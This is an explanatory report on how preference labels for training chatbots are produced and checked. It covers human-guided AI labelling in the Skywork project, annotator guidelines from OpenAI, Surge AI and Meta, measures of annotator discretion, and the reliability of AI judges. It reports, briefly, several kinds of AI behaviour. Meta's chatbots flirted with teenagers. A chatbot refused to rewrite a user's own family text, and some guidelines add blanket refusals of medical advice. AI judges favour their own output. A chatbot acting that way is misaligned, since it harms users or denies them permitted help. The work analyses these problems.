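Some developers use a small number of careful human labels to guide a large number of AI labels. In the Skywork project, for example, Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million after checking and filtering.

In the first stage, language models described each pair: what kind of task it was, whether it had an objective answer, how controversial it was, what a user would want, and how to judge it. Fewer than 20 annotators checked these descriptions and labelled some of the pairs, producing a "gold" set. AI judges labelled a larger "silver" set, which the researchers used to train a reward model.

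The researchers then tested the reward model on the gold set and looked for more pairs like the ones it got wrong. They retrieved up to eight similar pairs for each error and fewer for each correct answer, depending on the model's confidence. Several AI judges labelled the new pairs after seeing the most similar human-labelled examples, and the researchers combined the judges' answers. They repeated the whole cycle eight times.

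The second stage involved no annotators. Two reward models, one trained on the gold labels and one from the first stage, checked the remaining tens of millions of pairs, and AI judges decided some of the disputed cases. When people reviewed a sample, they agreed with 86% of the decisions to keep a label and 92% of the decisions to reverse one.

To compare ways of labelling, the team relabelled the gold set by four methods and measured how often each matched the original labels.

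| Labelling method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI judges alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI judges with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
| AI judges with human guidance and retrieved examples | 93% | 84% |

This comparison may overstate how much more reliable guided AI judges are than people. The gold labels came from annotators who could consult search engines and leading language models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. For many objective pairs, a model had marked each response correct or incorrect before the annotator read it. The people in the second row had to match those labels without the same help, and several of the models that helped the annotators were also among the AI judges.

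The judges had another advantage because their retrieved examples came from the gold set itself. The 93% and 84% therefore measure how well the judges could follow this team's labelling after seeing how it had handled similar pairs, not how often they would match other people. The annotators had also discarded any pair they couldn't decide on, which removed many of the cases where people would disagree.

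The project's other experiments are more convincing, because they measure the reward models trained on the labels. After eight rounds, the version with human guidance averaged 83.0 across the benchmarks, compared with 74.5 for a version that used only AI judges and a reward model. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs produced almost no improvement. Models wrote or labelled much of the benchmarks' content, so the benchmarks aren't neutral. On held-out human judgements, one Skywork model agreed with people 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o.

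In these experiments, the largest gains came from people who used AI tools and made the final decision themselves. When annotators saw only the conversation and two responses, their labels raised the average benchmark score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also saw the AI-written descriptions, and 3.2 when they could use search and language models as well. In a similar test, AI judges working alone added 0.1 points.

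The amount of human labeling was small. At the reported rate of 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, the team would have produced roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels, less than half a percent of the 26 million pairs. At the reported cost of $0.10 to $0.70 each, the labels would have cost about $8,000 to $80,000.

Such a small set of labels would be fairly easy to inspect, but it also gives a few people a lot of influence over the other 26 million labels. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their detailed instructions may miss minority preferences and that nobody can fully explain why the filters removed particular pairs. Rerunning the pipeline would require the gold labels, every intermediate reward model and the same AI judges, several of which were commercial models that their developers can change or withdraw at any time.

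## What annotator guidelines control and what they leave open

Human annotators also work from written instructions, which in principle anyone could inspect as easily as an AI judge's prompt. Guidelines can define the task, name and rank the criteria, decide particular cases in advance and forbid some content. They can't make a tired annotator read carefully, and they rarely cover every matter of taste. They also depend on broad words like "helpful", which, as Ghafouri and colleagues argue, people interpret differently.

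The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists common errors in preference data with a remedy for each. It recommends more specific guidelines where helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. For annotators who favour long answers or confident wrong ones, or whose standards drift, it mostly recommends measures other than guidelines, such as fact-checking, length-controlled evaluation and periodic audits.

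### InstructGPT's instructions

OpenAI's instructions to its InstructGPT contractors are the best-documented example of annotator guidelines. The excerpts in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* define three criteria. A helpful response answers the question the user meant to ask, clearly and without rambling. A truthful one doesn't invent facts, and it corrects a false premise in the question. A harmless one avoids physical, psychological or social harm, including harm from bad real-world advice.

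The instructions then rank truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness for most tasks. Contractors should make an exception only if one response is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task isn't in a high-stakes field such as medicine, law or loan applications.

Suppose one response is a detailed museum itinerary with a wrong opening time, and the other is a vague but accurate paragraph. Many contractors would apply the exception and choose the itinerary. A contractor who thinks an error that could waste a trip is more than slight would choose the paragraph under the same rule. The suggested test for borderline cases is which response one would rather get from a customer assistant, and the instructions end with the advice to use "best judgment".

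These excerpts come from the final evaluations. For the training data, OpenAI had the contractors put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. Anyone who uses the printed ranking to explain InstructGPT's behaviour will therefore misread the pairs where the criteria conflict. OpenAI also revised the instructions during the project as it found confusing passages and worked out what it wanted to measure, so the labels reflect several versions. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set their models' values, found no mention of any ranking in OpenAI's report on GPT-4 or its follow-up work.

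In a voluntary survey of OpenAI's contractors, all 19 who replied agreed that the instructions made their task clear, 11 of them strongly. Yet OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other on only about 73% of comparisons. Instructions that annotators find clear can still leave them a lot to decide.

Even short instructions can contain mistakes. In a separate task, OpenAI asked contractors to rate how plausibly a model had continued a piece of text. The instructions give the scale as 0 to 2, but then define points 1, 4 and 7, with 7 as the best. Further down, they treat a 2 as a plausible continuation, although a 2 would be close to the worst rating on the seven-point scale.

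Contractors could raise such problems in a shared chat room, where the researchers answered questions about edge cases. The answers were in effect part of the guidelines, but they weren't in the printed instructions. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) uses the chat room as evidence that OpenAI treated its annotators as an extension of the researchers' judgement. In the paper's two other models, annotators are a source of evidence or have the authority to decide. If annotators are an extension of the researchers, a gap in the guidelines is a defect that the researchers should fix, whereas annotators with authority would decide for themselves how to handle it.

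*AlpacaFarm* (2023), a project that simulates human feedback, gave annotators more freedom, instructing them to decide according to their own judgement and "your own preference". But the team also compared each annotator's choices with GPT-4's, and dropped one person who matched it only about half the time. That person may have been guessing, but a developer that removes annotators for disagreeing can reduce the freedom its guidelines give them.

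Another approach is to collect separate labels for each criterion, so that annotators don't have to decide which matters more. Meta did this for *Llama 2* (2023), with different guidelines for helpfulness and safety. A response with detailed instructions for making a bomb could be labeled the more helpful of two responses and also the less safe. Meta still had to decide how to balance the two criteria in training.

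### Surge AI's and Meta's documents

Some guidelines have reached the public by accident or through the press. In 2025 the data vendor Surge AI left an 83-page document called "Updated Safety Guidance" open to anyone with the link. Blum (2025), in *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public*, an article for the magazine Inc., describes its contents. Most of it consists of decisions about particular requests:

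| Request | Decision |
|---|---|
| "How do I break into an office building?" | Refuse |
| "How do people break into office buildings?" | Explain in general terms |
| An essay claiming that gay people push an agenda | Refuse |
| A good joke about gay people | Tell one that isn't insulting |
| Instructions for making a 3D gun | Refuse |
| How manufacturers make guns | Answer |

Such pairs of examples make labels more consistent, because annotators don't have to work out where "dangerous" begins. They also make the label depend on wording, since a burglar can easily ask the second question about office buildings instead of the first. The document classifies claims that AI will take over the world as unrelated to safety, and an annotator who applies this rule might not notice making a judgement on a contested subject.

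Its introduction says that most of the changes allow chatbots to do more than before. It warns workers who personally find a response fine but mark it as unsafe that "you may well be misreading the rules or overthinking it". The warning gives workers' own judgement a role only when it favours permitting a response.

Meta's internal "GenAI: Content Risk Standards" run to more than 200 pages and define what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when they build and train the company's chatbots. Reuters reviewed the standards in August 2025, and Global News reported its findings in *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. The standards permitted romantic or sensual conversations with children but forbade describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They suggested a picture of Taylor Swift holding an enormous fish as the response to a request for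 a topless picture of her covering herself with her hands. They also allowed a false article about a living person's health if it carried a disclaimer.

Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards. After Reuters asked about them, Meta removed the passages about children and called them erroneous and inconsistent with its policies. If Meta is right, an annotator who followed the standards exactly would have produced labels that broke company policy, and agreement between annotators would not have revealed the problem.

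The standards also state that acceptable outputs are not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", so they set a minimum. When both responses in a pair meet it, an annotator has to choose between them on some other basis.

A leaked document is weak evidence about any released model. To link the two, an investigator would need to show that annotators used the document, that their labels followed it, that a developer trained on those labels and that the training changed the model's behaviour. Surge said its document was several years old and "purely for our internal research", but it was last updated in July 2024, a year before the leak, and its introduction addresses data workers. Blum's account doesn't connect the guidelines to a particular chatbot. A summary by the news site Futurism says Surge's contractors train Anthropic's Claude and credits Inc. for this, but Blum's text names Google and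 OpenAI among Surge's clients and doesn't mention Claude.

The evidence is stronger for Meta, which confirmed that its document was authentic. The Wall Street Journal had already reported that Meta's chatbots flirted with teenagers. This behavior is consistent with the standards in the document, but the chatbots could also have learned it from other training data, and Meta admitted that it enforced its rules inconsistently. For InstructGPT, the developer's own paper describes both the instructions and the training, but it doesn't include the version of the instructions used in training. OpenAI also voluntarily published guidelines for ChatGPT in February 2023. According to *‘I can’t answer that’* (Kopytoff, 2023), the chatbot was supposed to decline requests for porn and, on subjects like racism, describe other people's viewpoints instead of judging a group as good or bad.

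Even a careful annotator would label the same responses differently depending on which of these documents they followed. Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with a cold remedy. Response A explains which ingredients overlap and suggests checking with a pharmacist, while response B only says that the assistant can't give medical advice.

| Guidelines | Likely label |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT, training | A, because helpfulness comes first |
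| InstructGPT, evaluation | A if its facts are right, otherwise probably B |
| Surge AI | B, because medical advice is never allowed |
| Meta | Either, if A avoids definitive advice such as "I recommend" |

### Measuring discretion

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) proposes a way to measure how much guidelines leave to the annotator. It calls this "discretion", a term borrowed from law, where judges must also weigh conflicting principles. Unlike court rulings, preference labels usually come with no published reasons and no way to appeal.

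The method first asks, for every pair and every principle separately, which response follows the principle better. The answer can also be "neither". Each pair then falls into one of three cases:

- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours a response and no principle favours the other.
- **Conflict:** at least one principle favours each response.
- **Indifference:** no principle favours either response.

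Only consensus leaves the annotator nothing to decide. Buyl and colleagues call a label arbitrary if it goes against a consensus, and they measure how often this happens:

arbitrariness = consensus pairs where the annotator chose the other response / consensus pairs where the annotator made a choice

For conflicts, they measure supremacy, meaning how often one principle wins against another:

supremacy of c over d = conflicts between c and d where the annotator sided with c / conflicts between c and d where the annotator made a choice

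Here is a toy dataset of 12 pairs with three principles. A dash means that the principle favours neither response.

| Number of pairs | Be helpful | Avoid harm | Refer to experts | Annotator chose | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | A | – | A | Consensus |
| 1 | – | B | B | A | Consensus |
| 2 | A | B | – | B | Conflict |
| 1 | A | B | – | A | Conflict |
| 2 | A | – | B | A | Conflict |
| 1 | A | – | B | B | Conflict |
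| 2 | – | – | – | A | Indifference |

Four pairs have a consensus and the annotator went against one of them, so arbitrariness is 1/4 = 25%. "Avoid harm" beat "be helpful" in two of their three conflicts, so its supremacy over "be helpful" is 67%. "Be helpful" also beat "refer to experts" in two of three conflicts, which gives the same supremacy.

To put all the principles on one scale, the method gives each a priority weight w, using the same formula that links a reward model's scores to labels:

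P(annotator sides with c over d) = σ(w(c) − w(d))

A 67% chance corresponds to a difference of 0.69 in weight. If "refer to experts" has a weight of 0, "be helpful" gets 0.69 and "avoid harm" gets 1.39. These weights predict that "avoid harm" beats "refer to experts" 80% of the time, although the two never conflicted in the data.

The last measure, discrepancy, is the share of pairs of principles that two annotators rank in opposite orders. If a second annotator ranked "avoid harm" first, "refer to experts" second and "be helpful" third, one of the three pairs would be reversed, for a discrepancy of 33%. Two unrelated rankings would have a discrepancy of 50% on average.

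### Discretion in two safety datasets

Buyl and colleagues applied these measures to 2,354 pairs from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's 2022 dataset and 16,422 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset from the PKU-Alignment group. They used 21 principles, such as "be helpful", "reject cruelty" and "protect free speech", and had GPT-4o judge which response followed each principle better.

The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs. In the rest, they either agreed or favored neither response. When they agreed, the human label went against them 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's data and 14.4% of the time in PKU's general preference labels. The table compares these labels with those of several models, including two reward models that the team trained on each dataset, with discrepancy measured against the human labels.

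| Source of labels | Arbitrariness, Anthropic | Arbitrariness, PKU | Discrepancy, Anthropic | Discrepancy, PKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 28.9% | 14.4% | – | – |
| Llama-3 reward model | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Mistral reward model | 22.9% | 13.1% | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |

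In Anthropic's human labels, the principles with the highest priority were rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. "Be helpful", "be obedient" and "protect free speech" ranked near the bottom. No principle took priority in every conflict. This ranking makes sense for labels about harmlessness, which suggests that the method detects a real pattern.

"Arbitrary" is too strong a word for the 28.9%, though. The researchers chose the principles afterwards, from Collective Constitutional AI, a project on public input into chatbot rules. They were not the annotators' guidelines, and Anthropic had mostly let its crowdworkers follow their own intuitions. Each principle favoured neither response in more than half the pairs, so one principle alone could create a consensus. If "be obedient" favoured response A and the other 20 principles favoured neither, a crowdworker's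 choice of B because it seemed slightly safer would count as arbitrary, even though the crowdworker had done what Anthropic asked.

Applying the principles also required discretion when GPT-4o was the annotator. In one example, a user asks whether government officials face the same traffic rules as everyone else. GPT-4o rated the response "Yes, I think so", with advice to check the law, as better following "support democracy" and "respect human rights". A person might reasonably have called both principles irrelevant. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o's own arbitrariness of under 1% mostly shows that it is consistent with its own judgments.

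The comparison also favours the other models because they could answer that neither response was clearly better, and the method then left that pair out of their scores. The human datasets record a choice for every pair, including close ones where the annotator may have guessed.

Some of the cases where human labels went against a consensus are probably ordinary errors. Reward models trained on the same labels went against a consensus only about 22% of the time in Anthropic's data, perhaps because random mistakes partly cancelled out in training. If so, the remaining 22% would reflect consistent differences between the crowdworkers' standards and GPT-4o's interpretation of the principles. In PKU's data, the reward models' rate was barely lower than the human rate.

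The paper also concludes that RLHF may fail to pass human priorities on to chatbots. After the team trained a Llama-3 chatbot with one of its reward models, the discrepancy between the chatbot's ranking of principles and the human ranking in Anthropic's data was 71.2%, compared with 69.0% before training. But the researchers measured this by asking the chatbot to judge pairs of responses, while RLHF had trained it to write them, and a small model can learn to write less harmful responses without becoming a better judge. This chatbot went against the consensus on 67% of Anthropic's consensus pairs, which is worse than guessing and suggests that it couldn't judge pairs properly.

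It is hard to write guidelines that reduce both conflict between principles and indifference. Adding principles would settle some pairs on which the current ones are indifferent, but would also create new conflicts. Narrower principles conflict less often because they apply to fewer pairs, which leaves more pairs without guidance.

### Whether models read the same rule alike

AI judges could reduce discretion if they all interpreted a written rule the same way. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues tested this in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), using OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published account of how its models should behave. They gave Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the full text and asked each to judge whether 5,000 responses from OpenAI's models complied with it.

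Claude flagged 48.1% of the responses as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Pairs of judges agreed 68% to 77% of the time, with an average of 72%. Fleiss' kappa, which extends chance correction to more than two judges, was 0.42. The 72% average is close to the agreement rate among OpenAI's human contractors, although judging compliance is a different task from choosing the better of two responses.

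The researchers checked the disagreements and concluded that most came from different interpretations, not oversights. In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the chatbot wrote one. o3 accepted the curriculum because it contained nothing false, but Claude rejected it because leaving out established theories made it inaccurate. The Model Spec's requirement of factual accuracy didn't settle whether an omission counts as an error.

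In another case, a user wanted their great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in slang and emojis, and the chatbot refused. Gemini approved of the refusal, citing a passage that lets the model push back when a request goes against the user's interests, while Claude objected to it, citing one that lets users transform their own text. Claude was sometimes the more lenient judge. It accepted an explanation of how banks assess loans that o3 rejected for lacking a disclaimer about financial advice.

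These figures probably overstate disagreement in everyday use, because the researchers wrote the scenarios to force a choice between two values. Some of the disagreement may come from a judge giving different answers on different runs. The models are from 2025, so current ones may agree more often.

Agreement on compliance doesn't determine preference labels either. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. The judges found every response compliant, so the specification gave no reason to prefer the more useful refusals.

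Zhang and colleagues also used disagreement between models to look for faults in the Model Spec. They generated more than 300,000 scenarios and compared the answers of 12 models. All five OpenAI models broke or possibly broke the Model Spec in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios, and in 5.1% of scenarios where those five disagreed strongly with each other. The researchers take this as a sign that the text contains contradictions or ambiguities.

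Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, object that models can disagree because of differences in training or ability. Models can also all resolve a contradiction the same way, which leaves no disagreement to observe. Xie and colleagues therefore examined the text of the Model Spec directly, dividing it into 405 rules, each with a condition for when it applies and a requirement on the model. They recorded each rule's authority level because the Model Spec already resolves conflicts between levels in favor of the higher one.

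Two rules at the same level count as inconsistent if, in some realistic situation, both apply and no response can satisfy both, even given the document's examples and exceptions. Checking all roughly 82,000 possible pairs would have been expensive, so the team sorted related rules into 32 groups and used a language model to look for contradictions within each group. This search produced 13 candidates, of which the researchers confirmed five, at about $11 per confirmed case.

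In one of the five cases, a user submits code that contains a syntax error and asks for explanatory comments, with only code in the reply. Fixing the error would break the rule against changing anything the user didn't ask to change, but leaving it would break the rule that code meant for use should run. OpenAI responded positively to the report and began discussing the cases internally.

Five contradictions among 405 rules is not many, though the method could have missed others. Together with the disagreement between judges, this suggests that vague words cause more trouble than contradictions. A developer can fix a contradiction by adding an exception, but terms like "accurate" or "in the user's interests" will need interpretation in every new case.

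*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes two remedies for ambiguous rules, both borrowed from law. One revises the rules to reduce disagreement about their meaning, as an agency amends its regulations. The other adds instructions for interpreting them, like the conventions courts use to read statutes. Both could make labels more consistent. But labelers can agree on an interpretation that the rule's writers didn't intend, so somebody still has to check that the labels follow the intended meaning.

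### Experiments that change the guidelines

The most direct test of what guidelines control would be to have annotators label the same pairs under different guidelines and count how many labels change. No published study appears to have done this with human annotators. OpenAI reversed the order of priorities in its guidelines between training and evaluation but reported no comparison of the labels under the two orders.

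The Skywork project came closest. In the experiment described earlier, human labels improved the reward model more when annotators also saw AI-written descriptions of each pair, which included guidelines for judging it. But Liu and colleagues gave annotators different pairs under each condition. This kept annotators from remembering earlier answers, but it also made it impossible to count changed labels. The descriptions also contained other information, such as whether the question had an objective answer, so the separate effect of the guidelines is unknown.

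The two datasets in Buyl and colleagues' study are also weak evidence that detailed rules make labels more predictable. PKU-Alignment defined 19 categories of harm and required any response that was safe in all of them to rank as safer than one that wasn't. Anthropic gave its crowdworkers much looser instructions. PKU-Alignment's labels went against a consensus half as often as Anthropic's, but the datasets also had different prompts and responses, which could also explain the gap.

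Their figures also suggest a rough limit on how many labels a change of priorities can alter. Reversing the order of two principles should affect only pairs on which they conflict. If 15% to 20% of pairs contain any conflict, a new ranking of the same principles should leave at least 80% of careful annotators' labels unchanged. This limit does not apply to a new definition of "harmful", or to a rule like Surge's on medical advice, because either can change which response a principle favours.

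A developer could test the effect of revised guidelines by adding a third panel, which uses them, to the two-panel relabelling test outlined earlier. Comparing the two original panels would show how many labels change even when the guidelines stay the same. Suppose the majority labels of the original panels match on 94% of pairs, while those of an original panel and the revised panel match on 84%. The new guidelines have then probably changed about 10% of the labels. With 200 pairs, the standard error of that 10-point difference would be around three percentage points.

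### Detailed rules and short principles

Detailed rules make individual annotators more consistent, but if a rule is wrong, everyone who follows it makes the same mistake. Suppose annotators with only a short principle choose the right response 84% of the time and make their errors independently. Annotators with detailed rules follow them 95% of the time, but the rules are wrong on 5% of pairs.

| Labels per pair | Right with a short principle | Right with detailed rules |
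|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 91% |
| 5, by majority | 97% | 95% |

The detailed rules do better than the short principle when each pair gets only one label, which is all most developers buy. The short principle does better with five labels per pair, because a majority vote can correct annotators' independent mistakes but not the errors they all make by following a faulty rule. It loses this advantage if annotators share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, or if they interpret the principle differently.

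Detailed rules are also easier to criticise. Reuters could quote the exact sentences in Meta's standards that permitted sensual conversations with children, and Meta could delete them. If Meta had only told its contractors to be "appropriate", some might have approved the same conversations, and journalists would have had no written rule to quote. But most contractors would probably have rejected those conversations, whereas under the written rule they were supposed to accept them.

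Short principles are most useful for requests that nobody anticipated. An annotator who knows the aim is to protect people from bad medical advice can see that telling someone to call an ambulance is different from suggesting a dose. Surge's rule that medical advice is "always prohibited" doesn't distinguish between the two without an explicit exception.

Developers can use detailed rules for forbidden content and well-understood cases, and short principles with reasons for the rest. They then need to know which labels came from rules and which from principles. A labelling interface could ask annotators to select the rule that decided their choice, or to mark that no rule did. Buyl and colleagues similarly call for datasets that record discretionary decisions and the reasons for them. Developers could then see how much of a dataset depends on discretion without using GPT-4o to estimate this,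 and could write new rules for the cases that annotators most often mark as undecided by the existing ones.

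## Whether AI feedback can stand in for human judgement

When guidelines leave a choice open, an AI judge will make it for less than a cent. The best argument for letting it is that chatbots trained on AI labels have won about as many comparisons as chatbots trained on human labels. But a win rate doesn't show whether the judge would give the same labels again, or whether it makes the same kinds of mistakes as the other models a developer might use to check it.

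### Order, repetition and wording

The simplest test of an AI judge is to show it the same two responses in reverse order. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports results from this test on LLMBar, an adversarial benchmark of 419 pairs. Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, changed its choice on 32% of pairs, and the much stronger MiniMax-M2.7 did so on 14.7%.

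Other recent tests found higher rates. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares chatbot answers containing advertisements, eight judges had an average swap error of 31.4%, and the best had 24.4%. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 picked the same position after the two responses were swapped on 55.6% of pairs in one dataset.

No fixed adjustment can correct position bias, because the position a judge favours depends on the task. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini compare school texts for readability and student essays for quality. When swapping the order changed the verdict, the model had chosen the first text 97% of the time for readability and 3% of the time for essays. The size of the effect also varies between models. On a set of summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 order-dependent verdicts from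 Claude Haiku 4.5 and 142 from DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Developers usually respond by running each comparison in both orders and averaging the results, as Lee and colleagues did. Brocai and Becker add that the problem matters less than it seems, because most reversals happen on pairs of nearly equal quality. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, reversing a verdict changes the log-likelihood by the difference between the two scores, so a reversal on a close pair changes it very little. On the readability texts, GPT-5.4-mini's verdict was the same in both orders for 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the furthest quarter. Only 22% of Gemma-3-4B's verdicts were the same in both orders, compared with 78% of GPT-5.4-nano's, but the two models' final rankings matched the teachers' ranking about equally well.

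This is a good defence of judges that rank texts, but a weaker one of judges that label training data. Developers often sample both responses from the same chatbot, which makes close pairs common. As Brocai and Becker point out, a judge that picks the longer response in close pairs will barely disturb a ranking. But a reward model can learn the same bias towards length from the judge's labels, as it did from the length-based label flips. Averaging the judge's results over both presentation orders doesn't remove the bias, because the same response is longer in each.

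Judges can also give different answers to the same request. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare 29 pairs of good responses 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of answers differed from the judge's most common answer for that pair. The median was only 4% to 6%, because most pairs were stable and a few were close to coin tosses. A majority vote needed 11 repeats to match the 50-answer verdict 95% of the time. Yagubyan also randomised the order of the responses, so position may explain some of the changes. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most probable output, reduced the inconsistency but did not remove it.

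The largest test of prompt wording is *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), which covers 25 judges and 880 items. Each judge evaluated an item twice under each of two instructions that made the same request in different words. To isolate the effect of rewording, *JudgeSense* subtracts the judge's agreement with itself on identical prompts from its agreement across the two wordings.

| Task | Agreement lost through rewording |
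|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Say whether a statement is true | 5.7 points |
| Choose the better of two responses | 4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | 3.4 points |

Choices between two responses were fairly robust. After accounting for the similarity of judges from the same company, the researchers couldn't show that the loss on that task exceeded two points, the threshold they had set for a meaningful loss. Coherence ratings remained the least stable, even when they collapsed the five-point scale to two categories. This should worry developers who use rubrics, because a criterion such as "the answer is well organised" requires much the same judgement.

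When given identical prompts, the judges in *JudgeSense* repeated their preference verdicts between 83% and 100% of the time. The ten people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated theirs 68% of the time after three days. AI judges are probably more repeatable than annotators in this narrow sense, although the two studies used different pairs and the people had longer to change their minds.

### When the judge is replaced

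That advantage lasts only while the same judge is in use. Developers replace judges when a better model comes out, and a company that hosts a judge can update or withdraw it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) measured the effect of changing the model but not the prompt, using old and new versions of three open models to score the same pool of machine-learning research proposals.

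Qwen 3.6 scored the proposals about a third of a standard deviation higher than Qwen 3.5, and 37% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. A uniform rise in scores would not affect preference labels, which depend only on which score is higher, but a change in ranking can. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score, although its written comments were still specific to each one. Its top 30% differed from the previous version's by 59%, compared with 70% for two random selections, so its scores had lost most of their value for selecting proposals.

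When the researchers gave both Qwen versions and both Gemma versions the same additional facts about each proposal, the gap between the old and new versions' scores barely changed. They recommend testing a new version with about 200 calls on a fixed set of proposals before anyone relies on it. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes a similar check for judges already in use. A developer keeps a set of items whose human labels never change and has the judge score them regularly, so any change in the scores must come from the judge.

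Hosted judges need this check most, because some vendors' model names are aliases that can later refer to a different version. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested for silent changes by having 12 judges rescore the same essays during its data collection. It found none, but the test covered only one collection period on one platform. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) found that verdicts on research papers drifted between model versions, and recommends fixing and reporting the version.

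None of these checks can restore a judge model that its provider has withdrawn. The old labels remain, but nobody can test how the judge would have responded to a reworded principle or have it label new pairs. A developer can avoid this by using an open-weight judge and keeping a copy, but then can't use any stronger model that is available only as a hosted service.

### Mistakes that judges share

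Suppose five annotators each choose the right response 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. A majority of them will be right with probability

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.84

Now suppose a developer asks one AI judge to label each pair five times. The judge is also right on 70% of pairs, but it makes the same mistake every time on the other 30%. The majority vote is still right on 70% of pairs. Because the five votes always agree, the labels may look more trustworthy than those from the annotators, who sometimes disagree.

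An AI judge tends to repeat its errors when asked the same question several times. Yang and colleagues sampled several answers from one judge, at a temperature that allows the answers to vary, and measured how strongly its errors were correlated, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. On LLMBar, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges. More calls to the same judge reduce random variation, which is a minor part of the error when correlations are this high.

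The usual remedy is a panel of different models. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would supply the same amount of information:

effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied it to several panels. The table uses 400 pairs from RewardBench 2 and also shows each panel's majority-vote accuracy on 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, the safety dataset.

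| Panel | Error correlation | Effective judges | Accuracy, RewardBench 2 | Accuracy, PKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 small open models | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% | 69.0% |
| 3 Gemini models | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% | 68.0% |
| All of these | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% | 71.3% |

The three strongest models came from three different companies but still made many of the same errors. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Using a model from another company as a second judge therefore provides a much less independent check than it seems to.

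Some of this correlation could come from faulty reference labels, though. If 4% of the labels are wrong, every good judge will appear to make a mistake on the same 4% of pairs. Three independent judges, each right 96% of the time, would then score about 92%, and their errors would appear to have a correlation of 0.46. Hossain and colleagues showed that label noise hardly affects their figure for ten open-model judges, but those judges make so many errors of their own that a few bad labels matter little. They say their experiment doesn't identify why the frontier models' errors are correlated.

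*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used a better reference, the majority label from 100 annotators on each item. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors were correlated, so their nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On a second dataset, the panel was right 77.7% of the time and its best member 84.2%. People's errors were also correlated, but less so, and their votes were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes across three datasets.

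Panels sometimes help. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling shop products, calculated that its 21 combinations of model and prompt amounted to only 2.6 effective votes, but the panel still beat every individual judge. A developer who doesn't know which judge is best may reasonably prefer a panel to a guess. But a unanimous panel can still be wrong. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been wrong when unanimous.

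### Self-preference

A judge may also favour text because it wrote that text. This is called self-preference, and it is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may in fact be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compared each judge's scores for its own responses with "gold" judgments from other sources, and counted as bias only the amount by which the judge's scores were higher.

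Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that this is still not enough. A model that gets a question wrong may also be unable to recognise the right answer, so it will sometimes vote for its own wrong answer out of ignorance. To separate ignorance from self-preference, they took questions the judge had got wrong and replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer. If the judge voted for the other model's answer as often as it had voted for its own, the cause wasn't self-preference.

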